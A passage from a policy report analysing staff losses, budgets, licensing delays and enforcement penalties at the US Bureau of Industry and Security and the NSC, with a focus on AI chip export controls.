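Curlee's figure of fewer than 50 policy experts at the NSC dates from June 2025, and there appears to be no reliable public count for late 2026. If the staff is still that small, its part in the November rule shows that a few people with the president's support can produce a chip control, but not whether they got the technical details right or wrote much of the text themselves. Drafting a Commerce rule goes well beyond the role a White House official described to Axios in 2025, which was that the smaller NSC would "coordinate and advise — not carry out — policy".

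### Proposals to rebuild the staff

Curlee wants the next administration to bring the policy staff back to 100 to 200 people, restart the committees and protect dissenting staff from retaliation. Congress has set a maximum size for the NSC but no minimum, and presidents of both parties have resisted laws about how it should work. The commission that investigated the Iran-contra scandal advised against such laws in 1987. A minimum would be easy to evade, since a president can fill the positions and ignore the people in them.

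Chip policy depends less on whether the staff numbers 60, as O'Brien proposed, or 200 than on whether a few staff members understand chips and have someone senior who listens to them. The group that developed the 2022 controls was small.

Finding those people may be the hardest part. Curlee expects experienced officials to be wary of joining the NSC after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over supposed disloyalty. Gailmard and Patty's theory would predict the same wariness. Curlee estimates that even a willing recruit who started when the next president takes office in January 2029 would need until 2030 to learn the job.

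## Audits and staffing data on the Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS staff are easier to count than NSC staff because BIS lists its positions in its budget requests to Congress. Congressional investigators examined the bureau twice around the time the 2025 departures began. They found that BIS was already struggling to match its staff to its workload, so the later departures can't explain all of its weaknesses.

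### The bureau before the departures

In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, about American chips that kept turning up in Russian weapons. They concluded that BIS had too little money and relied too heavily on chip companies to follow the rules voluntarily. They wanted Congress to fund more staff, BIS to impose larger fines, and outsiders to review the companies' compliance plans. Their own party ran BIS at the time, so partisanship probably doesn't explain the criticism. But the chips in Russian missiles are mostly cheap, common parts that pass through many distributors. BIS might do better at tracking AI servers, which are expensive and come from a handful of makers.

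GAO conducted its audit from February 2024 to June 2025. The auditors compared 11 years of budget requests with BIS data, interviewed officials at BIS, State, Defense and Energy, and judged BIS's planning against the federal personnel office's guide. The audit's staffing and workload figures stop in 2023 or 2024, so they predate the departures.

| Part of BIS | Funded positions, 2013 | Funded positions, 2024 | Vacant at end of fiscal 2024 |
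|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | 14 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 19 |
| Technology supply-chain office | 0 | 104 | 18 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | 52 |

According to GAO, BIS's funding roughly doubled over the same years, or rose 52% after inflation. The Senate staff had called the budget essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. Only a small part of the difference comes from GAO starting in 2013, when an $8.2 million cut made the budget unusually low. Export Administration, however, gained only one staff position in 11 years.

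### Applications per position

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. The number of applications per Export Administration position rose by just over half, from about 114 in 2013 to 174 in 2023, using the 2024 figure for positions.

Licensing officers must each have handled far more than 174 applications, because many people in Export Administration don't handle licenses. Some investigate whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs, and others help screen foreign investment or oversee compliance with arms treaties. But the office also received a third fewer requests to classify products, and reviews of which agency controls an item fell by 84%. The total work GAO counted per Export Administration position rose by 34% if every item is weighted equally, though an addition to the Entity List surely takes more work than a routine classification.

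Applications also grew for reasons unrelated to chips. Commerce took over the licensing of certain firearms and ammunition from the State Department in March 2020, and BIS tightened controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Licensing officers who specialize in firearms can't easily take over applications involving data centers.

### No plan for how many people BIS needs

BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. The plan estimated how often employees did each task and how long it took, and recommended hiring for 2018 through 2022. GAO found that BIS stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after 2017. BIS couldn't confirm whether anyone had used it since, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

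In March 2024 a Commerce planning office wrote a document calling for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the document's numbers came from a staffing model but did not provide the model when GAO asked for the underlying analysis. BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead.

Nobody has a well-supported estimate of how many licensing officers BIS should have, so neither critics of the 2025 losses nor the administration can show whether 218 positions were the right number or fewer are enough. Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to write a long-term plan. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

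### What the reviewing departments could see

Adding reviewers at State, Defense and Energy helps little if they can't see the evidence. BIS handles applications in its own unclassified system and passes them to the other departments through Defense's classified one. It keeps its reports on whether foreign buyers are genuine on a separate classified website, which only a few people at Defense and Energy could access. Energy officials told GAO that they didn't always know a report existed, so they might not look for it.

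BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernizing its computer systems, but Congress held the bureau's funding at the previous year's level. BIS also said that the Defense Department was responsible for changes to the shared system.

Even when a department won an argument over a license, BIS could later undo the result. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS did not consult Defense first, but it acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licenses and said they were redundant or irrelevant. On three licenses, the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and on two, they concerned goods or uses that weren't part of the application. BIS said it had imposed conditions on the remaining two licenses.

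The seven licenses are a tiny share of tens of thousands of applications, and GAO doesn't say whether any involved AI chips. But Defense officials came across the removed conditions while looking up precedents for new cases, so there may be more. BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to refer such disagreements for interagency discussion instead of removing conditions itself. The agreement wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the departments had already been through the dispute process.

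These problems predate the 2025 departures, and a staff shortage doesn't seem to explain them. BIS controlled the final text of the license and much of the information, which gave it an advantage over even a fully staffed department.

### Three measures of the losses since 2024

*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a spring 2026 Bloomberg investigation republished by Transport Topics, reports that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. The figure comes from the federal personnel office. The percentage is consistent with GAO's audit, which listed 585 positions and 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, leaving 533 employees. After the decline, about 430 remained. Because 101 is the net loss, the number of departures was higher if BIS hired anyone during that period.

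Bloomberg used LinkedIn profiles, BIS's website and interviews to count departures from Export Administration, and found that nearly a fifth of 218 employees, or roughly 40 people, had left. The 218 is the number of positions in a March 2024 budget request. Some of those positions were empty, so the true share of employees who left was probably a little higher. The count may also have missed people without public profiles. But it starts in March 2024, so it could include ordinary departures during Biden's last year, and it doesn't subtract replacements.

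The Wire China gave a much higher figure in September 2025, reporting that BIS had lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. Bloomberg also calls its group "rulemaking and licensing staff", but Export Administration employs many people who do neither. Both figures could be right if nearly all the departures came from policy and licensing and happened early, since 40 departures from a group of about 133 would be a 30% loss. Reassignment could also explain the difference, because someone who moved from licensing to a tariff investigation would leave the licensing staff but still work in Export Administration.

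The personnel office's 19% is the best figure for the bureau as a whole. The Wire China's figure may be more accurate for the specialists who write and apply the chip rules, but it can't be checked against a public list of those specialists because none exists.

Bloomberg also reported that about half of the roughly 85 people in the technology supply-chain office had left. That headcount is again consistent with GAO's figures, which show 104 positions and 18 vacancies, or 86 people. Export Administration and the supply-chain office together would then account for more than 80 departures. If BIS replaced few of these people, the rest of the bureau, which is mostly Export Enforcement, lost fewer than 20 of its roughly 240 employees. This estimate is rough because it mixes net and gross figures, but most of the losses seem to have been among the people who write rules and process licenses, not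 the investigators.

### Which people left

By spring 2026, 10 of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three different people. At least 13 people at the level of division director or above had resigned, retired or lost their jobs. Nine of them had worked at BIS for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing had left, along with at least 15 licensing officers and several senior advisers and engineers. Some of the remaining senior staff were doing two jobs.

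Export Administration had no permanent head either. The White House had withdrawn its nominee, Landon Heid, and the acting head was due to move to another part of Commerce. An experienced career official could fill the post temporarily, but BIS had fewer to choose from because so many had left.

The International Policy Office had no staff. The Biden administration had set it up to handle policy toward particular countries and to work with allies on export controls. With that office empty and the State Department's technology office closed, fewer people were left to persuade other governments to adopt matching rules.

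The supply-chain office also narrowed its plans as it shrank. In mid-2025 the administration said the office would issue new rules to limit Chinese access to American cars, telecom networks, drones and data centers. By July 2026 it was concentrating on a rule about cars. Kessler (2026) told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS would consider rules for other industries in the future and expected the office's workload to stay steady. Losing about half its staff may have led the office to focus on one industry, but the administration was also keeping a trade truce with China, which gave it a separate reason to wait.

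Someone familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked after Trump took office. If so, disagreement came before at least some of the departures, as the reverse-causation hypothesis predicts. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust" of career staff. Both accounts describe a conflict between career officials and new leaders, but they differ on who was at fault.

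### More money, mostly for enforcement

BIS had money for licensing officers while it was losing them, so budget cuts did not cause the losses. It received $191 million in both 2024 and 2025. In the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the administration asked for $303 million and an increase from 585 to 830 positions, with 226 of the new positions in Export Enforcement and 19 in Export Administration. Congress settled on $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

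The 19 new people in Export Administration were to be engineers and other technical staff who would support investigations, not process licenses. They would tell investigators whether an export had needed a license and testify in court. BIS had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 investigators. Because it also planned to add 193 investigators, each expert would have supported between six and seven of them, up from between four and five, although BIS said that the 19 hires would keep the ratio similar.

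The case for more investigators was stronger. BIS said its agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Elsewhere in the same document, it gave the average as 26 cases plus 19 leads. Agencies asking for money have an interest in looking overworked, and GAO's complaint about BIS's planning applies here too. But even a large error would leave BIS agents with many more cases than their counterparts.

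The administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS for 2027. Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, estimates that about $255 million of this is for enforcement. Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the enforcement unit would receive $301 million, up from $122 million in 2026, and grow from 299 positions to 669. Kessler's figures are more useful because they cover the whole unit in both years. By those figures, enforcement would receive two-thirds of the budget and 83% of the increase. It would also have 65 officers overseas instead of 25.

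Export Administration would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for technical experts, again to support enforcement, and another $20 million for its tariff investigations. Kessler listed no increase for drafting rules or deciding ordinary license applications.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to licensing officers, because BIS can't charge for license applications.

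### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | Nothing for the full year by early December 2026 |

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal year 2027 appropriations bill on May 13, 2026, by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill funds several departments, so the narrow margin doesn't mean that BIS's funding was controversial. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft in November.

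In 2026 the final amount was much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's. If that happened again, BIS would still get over $400 million, because the Senate's draft is now much higher. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, BIS has to manage on roughly its 2026 budget. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that a stopgap law signed in September keeps most programs at that level until December 11.

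Hiring is harder to track than funding. In spring 2026 BIS was aiming to add 100 people by July, according to Transport Topics, almost as many as the 101 it had lost. There appears to be no public count of how many started. In July Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, but not how many were filled. That total is only 52 more than the unit had in 2024, although Bloomberg had described the 2026 money as paying for "hundreds" of new enforcement roles.

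To fill all 1,077 positions, BIS would have to grow to about two and a half times its spring 2026 staff. The recruits would need training, and the people best able to teach them about chips are among those who left. As in the Brazilian municipalities, BIS could lose capacity without a drop in headcount if it replaces licensing specialists with an equal number of new investigators.

### Policy choice or lost capacity

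The administration's budget requests are some of the best available evidence of what it wanted from BIS, because it chose the numbers itself. It wanted far more investigators, and asked to more than double the number of enforcement positions. A president who wanted weak controls would be unlikely to do that, so the requests are evidence against the simplest version of the reverse-causation hypothesis, in which Trump rejected export controls and therefore shrank the bureau.

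Export Administration is the harder case, since slow licensing works against Trump's aim of selling more AI chips. The administration asked for slightly more positions there, which suggests it did not set out to lose a fifth of the staff. But the same budget document describes plans for a "leaner organization" with fewer unnecessary license requirements, and officials may have thought the office could manage with fewer people. They may also have cared more about having obedient staff than about having enough staff. Moe's theory would predict something like this, with slow licensing as an unwanted side effect.

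The empty International Policy Office fits the hypothesis better. The Biden administration created the office, and its staff had worked on measures against Russia and cooperation with allies, both of which mattered less to Trump. Restoring the staff would probably have changed little unless the White House also wanted that work done.

### Experience, authority and difficulty

The nine senior officials who left after a decade or more at BIS had at least 90 years of combined experience there, which a headcount doesn't measure. Their departure could matter less if the remaining staff know the same things, and a newcomer from a chip company may understand the hardware better than a veteran did. But an outside hire is less likely to know how a particular Malaysian distributor behaved on its last five licenses.

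Headcounts also don't show who has the authority to decide license applications. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, although earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual cases. If that is right, a licensing officer can properly complete work on a case without deciding its outcome. The person familiar with BIS's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

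Career staff reportedly warned Kessler that the affiliates rule, which covers companies owned by listed parties, would be difficult to implement, though a person familiar with the bureau disputes that they did. BIS issued the rule and suspended it within weeks, after China had cited it as a reason for restricting rare earth exports. If staff did warn him, BIS had the expertise it needed in this case and its leaders chose not to use it, so extra staff would not have helped.

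In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Their account calls for some caution because they have left the department and the secretary they describe is under heavy political attack. But if it is accurate, hiring hundreds of agents would produce more evidence but not necessarily more action.

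Headcount also doesn't measure how BIS deals with companies. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. An exporter who can't get a clear answer about a complicated rule may break it by accident, and the new agents would then spend time investigating honest mistakes.

GAO's workload table also counts all applications equally, although some are harder to review than others. An application to export hunting rifles counts as much as one to ship AI servers to Malaysia, which may require an officer to work out who really owns the buyer, who will rent the computing power, and whether anyone could move the machines to China.

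## Licensing statistics and the causes of delay

BIS has taken much longer to process license applications since 2023. The loss of staff should show up most clearly in licensing, but it can't fully explain the delay, because most of the increase in the official average processing time came in 2024, before the wave of departures.

### How much slower licensing became

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023. Bloomberg's investigation compared this with an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, but the two averages cover different sets of applications, so they do not show that waits doubled. The 38-day average covers everything BIS licenses, from firearms to supercomputers, for every destination. The 76-day average comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, which collected the data from members such as Intel and AMD. According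 to Transport Topics, it covers chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

There appears to be no public figure for how long the association's members waited in 2023, so the two averages can't show how much slower any one kind of license became. Someone familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they have a possible use in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. The 76-day figure may therefore reflect unusually difficult cases.

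BIS has since published a better comparison in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

| Period | Average time | Applications processed | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 38 days | 37,943 | All BIS licenses |
| Calendar 2024 | 60 days | Not in the report | All BIS licenses |
| First half of 2025 | 76 days | Not public | Trade group members' chip exports to allies |
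| Calendar 2025 | 62 days | About 30,500 | All BIS licenses |

Licensing times rose from 38 days to 62, and 22 of the 24 extra days had appeared by the end of 2024, before the administration took office. Critics of the administration tend to leave this out. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the two figures and told BIS's leaders that the bureau's work had nearly stopped on their watch.

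There is some reason to doubt the 60-day figure, because the current leadership published it while arguing that waits had hardly changed, and BIS had still not released its 2024 annual report when Warren wrote. Other evidence suggests that licensing slowed before Trump returned. Exporters complained to BIS in February 2024 about long waits, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Group Presents Export Compliance, Enforcement Challenges to BIS* (2024). BIS had also stopped issuing new licenses for many firearms exports in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), and any delayed applications that it decided after the pause would have raised the 2024 average. Industry officials said that the Biden administration's chip rules had brought a surge of applications that worsened an existing shortage of licensing officers.

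### Applications that the average misses

BIS calculates its average processing time from completed applications. Suppose another 2,000 applications had each been pending for a year at the end of 2025. Including them would raise the average from 62 days to about 81. The official average would therefore get worse as BIS decided those applications and cleared the backlog.

*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a business group. Two-thirds of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had licenses pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licenses used to take one to three months.

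An earlier survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, asked exporters for their average waits between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. More than half reported averages above 180 days, a third reported 300 days or more, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. Two-thirds of the companies were in the semiconductor industry. CSIS distributed the survey through trade associations that want faster licensing, and it acknowledges that frustrated companies were more likely to respond. The official average could still be accurate, since it also includes thousands of routine licenses for products these companies don't make.

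### Fewer applications, even fewer decisions

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025. The person familiar with BIS's operations said that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If both figures compare the same two years, the number of licenses processed per application received fell by roughly 12% (0.75 / 0.85 ≈ 0.88).

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the backlog grew. If 30,500 was a 25% drop, BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it received as many as it processed that year, it received about 34,600 in 2025, and the backlog grew by around 4,000. That is consistent with the "thousands" of stalled applications that Reuters reported in August 2025 (carried by Marine Link as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, 2025). A month later, The Wire China (2025)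 reported tens of thousands, which is hard to believe because even 20,000 would be about seven months' worth of incoming applications, in a year when BIS processed 30,500.

The fall in applications also weakens the simplest staffing explanation for the delays, which is that too few people were left to handle the work. Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its staff, but it had 15% fewer applications to handle, so the number per remaining employee rose by only about 5%. Headcount alone can't explain long delays unless the losses were concentrated among licensing officers, though the loss of people who knew how to handle difficult files still could.

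BIS's workload may have fallen partly because its delays discouraged companies from applying for licenses. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain sales because they couldn't predict when a license would arrive, and one-fifth were restructuring their business to avoid some controlled items.

### Five possible causes

Each of the main explanations for the delays predicts a different pattern.

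| Cause | When delays should appear | Where files should wait | Which exports should suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of licensing officers | Growing through 2025 and lasting until replacements learn the work | Before an officer picks up or finishes the file | Technologies whose specialists left, for any country |
| Pause in processing | Early 2025, followed by a period of catching up | On hold soon after filing | Nearly all new applications |
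| Government shutdown | The last quarter of 2025 and shortly after | At BIS and the reviewing departments | Nearly everything |
| Kessler's personal review | From March 2025 | After career staff and the departments have finished | Nearly everything, unless the company can reach Kessler |
| Trade talks | Rising and falling with the negotiations | Wherever staff need a policy decision | Mostly exports to China |

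The licensing pause is the best-documented cause of delay. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reports that BIS began putting many new applications on hold around February 5, 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association told members that there was no formal hold. It said acting BIS head James Rockas had asked to review licenses to make sure they fit the administration's policy, and that licensing officers worried about legal deadlines marked files as on hold while they waited.

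A former senior official complained to senators that Rockas was deciding cases that all the departments had already agreed on. Staff reportedly printed the applications and handed them over. Some processing resumed in late February, around the time Rockas lost the acting post (Export Compliance Daily, *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, 2025). Kessler reinstated the pause after taking over in March, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Political appointees chose at least this part of the slowdown, which began before most of the departures could have had much effect.

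The shutdown lasted 43 days, or about 12% of the year. Processing fell by about the same percentage relative to applications, so a complete halt in reviews could account for the whole drop. But BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews, and companies probably filed fewer applications while it lasted. The shutdown also can't explain the delays that companies reported in the spring and summer of 2025, or those that continued well into 2026.

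Kessler's reported veto over nearly every license is harder to assess because BIS hasn't confirmed how it works. Bloomberg's sources say Kessler now has a computer system for checking applications. BIS processed about 120 applications per working day in 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take ten hours a day, so Kessler must either approve most of them with little review or let them pile up.

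Kessler reportedly tells executives to call if they want a license approved. If a phone call is enough, the application was probably ready for a decision and not delayed by a shortage of licensing officers. Companies in the CSIS survey also said that some applications, mainly for China, seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders gave policy guidance.

Trade talks would also explain that pattern. In May 2025 BIS was suspending and revoking existing licenses for exports to China, including chip-design software and civil aviation items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). In the CSIS survey, companies that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, versus 135 days for the others. The second group had only seven companies, and CSIS didn't ask where each delayed shipment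 was going. Still, 135 days is well over the legal limit. Reuters also found delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America, which had little to do with negotiations in Beijing.

The evidence that lost staff caused delays is mostly indirect. Companies told CSIS that applications waited a long time before BIS assigned an officer, and that too few of its staff understood semiconductors. Former officials had warned in February 2025 that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technologies, so one resignation could leave nobody who knew a subject well. In April 2026 BIS gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other friendly countries eight more months to apply for approved status because, S&P Global reports, it said it needed more time to process applications. The administration had no obvious reason to delay these companies, which makes a lack of capacity a more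 likely explanation.

The pause and the review by political appointees probably did more than the departures to slow licensing in early 2025. Losing specialists probably made it harder to catch up afterward. Nobody outside the government can say precisely how much each cause contributed to the delay, because BIS doesn't publish where applications are waiting.

### Are career staff to blame?

The administration says it slowed some approvals for good reason. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" sensitive decisions had ended. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS used to approve licenses too easily, even for companies on the Entity List. The person familiar with BIS's operations attributed the lower number of licenses processed to the shutdown and a fall in applications, not tighter control.

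BIS has figures that support part of this. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, while the Trump administration granted 16 between April and December 2025. The rate fell from about 44 a month to fewer than two. A president is entitled to make that change, and it would have happened even with a full staff. But those 2,100 licenses were only one or two percent of the applications BIS processed in four years, so BIS could refuse such licenses without delaying unrelated exports such as sonar for Latin America.

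Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's head in Trump's first term, has defended Kessler's judgment. She praised him for replacing the Biden administration's planned national caps on chip exports with confidential, case-by-case license requirements, such as those in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. She also said that "massive geopolitical issues" now shape everything to do with China. Unlike a national cap, case-by-case review can distinguish a trustworthy buyer from a risky one in the same country. But it takes more expert time per sale, which makes it a poor fit for an agency that is losing experts.

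William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, makes the opposite case in CSIS's *Management Matters*. Reinsch has seen some administrations trust career staff and others rely on a few political aides who didn't know the law, and argues that trusting career staff works better because they mostly try to do what their leaders ask. In Reinsch's view, sending every application to the under secretary created the backlog. This is an experienced manager's opinion, and its main evidence on waiting times is the CSIS survey, but it explains why applications could be delayed even with enough staff to review them.

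In a May 2026 essay for RealClearMarkets, John Wagner, a former Trump appointee at two other departments, blames career staff for the delays. He argues that Biden-era "holdovers" paralyzed licensing and stalled a replacement for the AI diffusion rule to preserve the old policy. The earlier argument about political control makes this claim worth taking seriously, since officials who spent years building chip controls might well resist a president who wants to sell more chips.

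Wagner offers no licensing data, though, and the public evidence mostly counts against the theory. Political appointees ordered the reviews that held up licenses in early 2025, and an industry official said that licensing officers were "quite frustrated" about the hold. Licenses also still took a long time after many of the senior holdovers had left. Kessler accuses the old system of approving too much, while Wagner accuses its staff of blocking too much. Both could be right if staff were lenient toward Huawei's suppliers and strict toward buyers in friendly countries, but neither has shown that they were.

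The most candid official account came from Tim Mooney, a career employee who was then acting head of the division that writes BIS's rules. In June 2025 he told an industry advisory committee that licenses were still moving but that some were taking "a little bit longer". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reports that a committee member replied that they hadn't seen a license since January. Mooney also said that new people had added many steps for getting things cleared. His account supports Reinsch's explanation, and he had little to gain by criticizing the leadership.

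### Less contact with exporters

BIS has also become harder to talk to. According to Reuters, Under Secretary Kessler urged staff soon after taking office to limit their communication with companies, and later wanted all meetings listed in a spreadsheet. In Zheng's survey, 57% of companies complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers. BIS also reportedly cut most of its work with its six technical advisory committees, through which industry experts comment on the rules, and postponed its annual conference for exporters.

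Licensing can slow down when officers can't talk informally with companies. An officer who can call an engineer may settle a question about a chip in ten minutes, while a formal request for information pauses the review clock and leads to an exchange of letters. Reinsch says BIS's own experts learn about new technology mainly from the companies that make it. An office that has lost specialists needs those conversations even more.

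Law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) links both the reduced engagement and the slower licensing to staff turnover and the shutdown, among other factors. But a lack of staff does not explain well why the remaining officials were told to talk to companies less. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before, so its exporter services office evidently still had staff to respond to companies. Some of the additional inquiries may have been about delayed licenses.

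CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that by late 2026, government training and outreach for exporters had slowed while fines had risen. In November, Powers proposed four steps to keep compliance manageable.

### Bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, and Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in June 2026. According to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026), the motives for the bill included concern about licensing delays and uncertainty about "is informed" letters, which BIS uses to tell individual companies that they need a license.

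The Senate bill would create new technical advisory committees for fields such as chips, AI and robotics (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026). Members would sign nondisclosure agreements and serve for three years. This would restore some of the lost contact with industry. The House version would also make BIS presume denial for sensitive technology (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). That might speed up refusals, but it wouldn't help a company waiting to send a routine product to Canada.

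A separate House bill, the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act, addresses delay more directly. According to Congress.wiki, it would require BIS to decide applications within 90 days, give an explanation to any applicant still waiting after 120, and involve subject-matter experts. It would also require a GAO audit. BIS already has a 90-day limit and often misses it, so repeating the deadline may achieve little. The reporting requirements would be more useful. A law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to report each year on applications involving companies on the Entity List and a similar military list, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), but those reports leave out most licenses.

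Under the new bill, BIS would report each quarter how many applications it received, put on hold, sent to other departments or signed off at each level. Congress Docket says it would also have to report average and median times by country and product type. If most applications were waiting for a licensing officer, a staff shortage would be the likely cause. If officers had signed them but nobody had issued the licenses, the problem would lie with BIS's leaders. If only applications for China had long waits, trade policy would be the likely cause. Comparing technologies that lost their specialists with those that kept them would be the best test of how much expertise matters, but BIS would also have to disclose which officers left and when.

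## Enforcement records and estimates of chip smuggling

BIS imposed much more in fines in 2025 than in 2024 even though it had fewer employees, the opposite of what would be expected if enforcement depended on staff. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's monetary penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Administrative penalties for 2026 were already double the 2025 amount.

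One reason they didn't is that most of the people who left BIS were not investigators, as the staffing data suggest. The penalty totals are also a poor measure of how much enforcement BIS does.

### What the penalty totals count

A few companies account for most of the penalty money. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, received a $95 million penalty in July 2025. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. David Peters, who runs Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that this was the maximum the law allowed (Peters (2026)). The maximum is normally twice the value of the illegal transaction, so the equipment was worth about $126 million. The same investigation of a $10 million sale could have led to a fine of at most $20 million.

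Using 2024 as the baseline also makes the 2025 increase look larger. Peters called the Applied Materials fine the second-largest "stand-alone" penalty BIS had ever imposed. The largest was a $300 million settlement with Seagate, a maker of hard drives, in April 2023. Compared with 2023, the 2025 total looks like a return to an earlier level.

Large cases also take years. Reuters reported in November 2023 that prosecutors were investigating Applied Materials, and the Justice Department said Cadence's illegal exports took place between 2015 and 2021. Much of the work behind the recent fines was therefore done before the 2025 departures. If those departures damaged investigations, the totals might not fall until 2028 or later.

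The official figures don't all cover the same period. Peters reported $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), plus more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures (confiscated money and property) and $5 million in restitution. The total, about $278 million, is less than Kessler's $324 million for penalties alone. Kessler probably used calendar years or counted cases differently, but the testimony doesn't specify. The Applied Materials settlement falls in both fiscal and calendar year 2026.

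The totals also leave out every violation that BIS failed to detect. An agency that lost the ability to detect smuggling could still collect large fines from cases it had already opened.

### Officials on their own resources

Peters said in February 2026 that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread thin" and that violators were exploiting its limited numbers. Five months later, Kessler said agents had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Both were asking Congress for money, but they were also defending the administration's record, which gave them some reason not to admit that smugglers were exploiting a shortage of agents.

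Peters said BIS had adapted by concentrating on the cases most likely to deter others. That is sensible, but it could raise total penalties while reducing the number of violations investigated. A large settlement with a well-known American company gets attention, and the company can pay, whereas a shell company in Malaysia may have closed by the time BIS works out who owned it.

This is also a problem for the claim that new agents would pay for themselves. Export Enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025, so the $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution came to more than three dollars for each dollar of funding. But that is an average, and the next hundred agents might pursue smaller cases or smugglers who can't pay. The $87 million also excludes the cost of the federal prosecutors who helped obtain the criminal penalties.

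Some losses in enforcement were small but hard to make up for. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had not filled posts for export control officers in China, and that Dan Clutch, the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, was retiring. Export control officers do end-use checks abroad, where they can physically inspect goods that analysts in Washington can't.

### How likely a fine has to be

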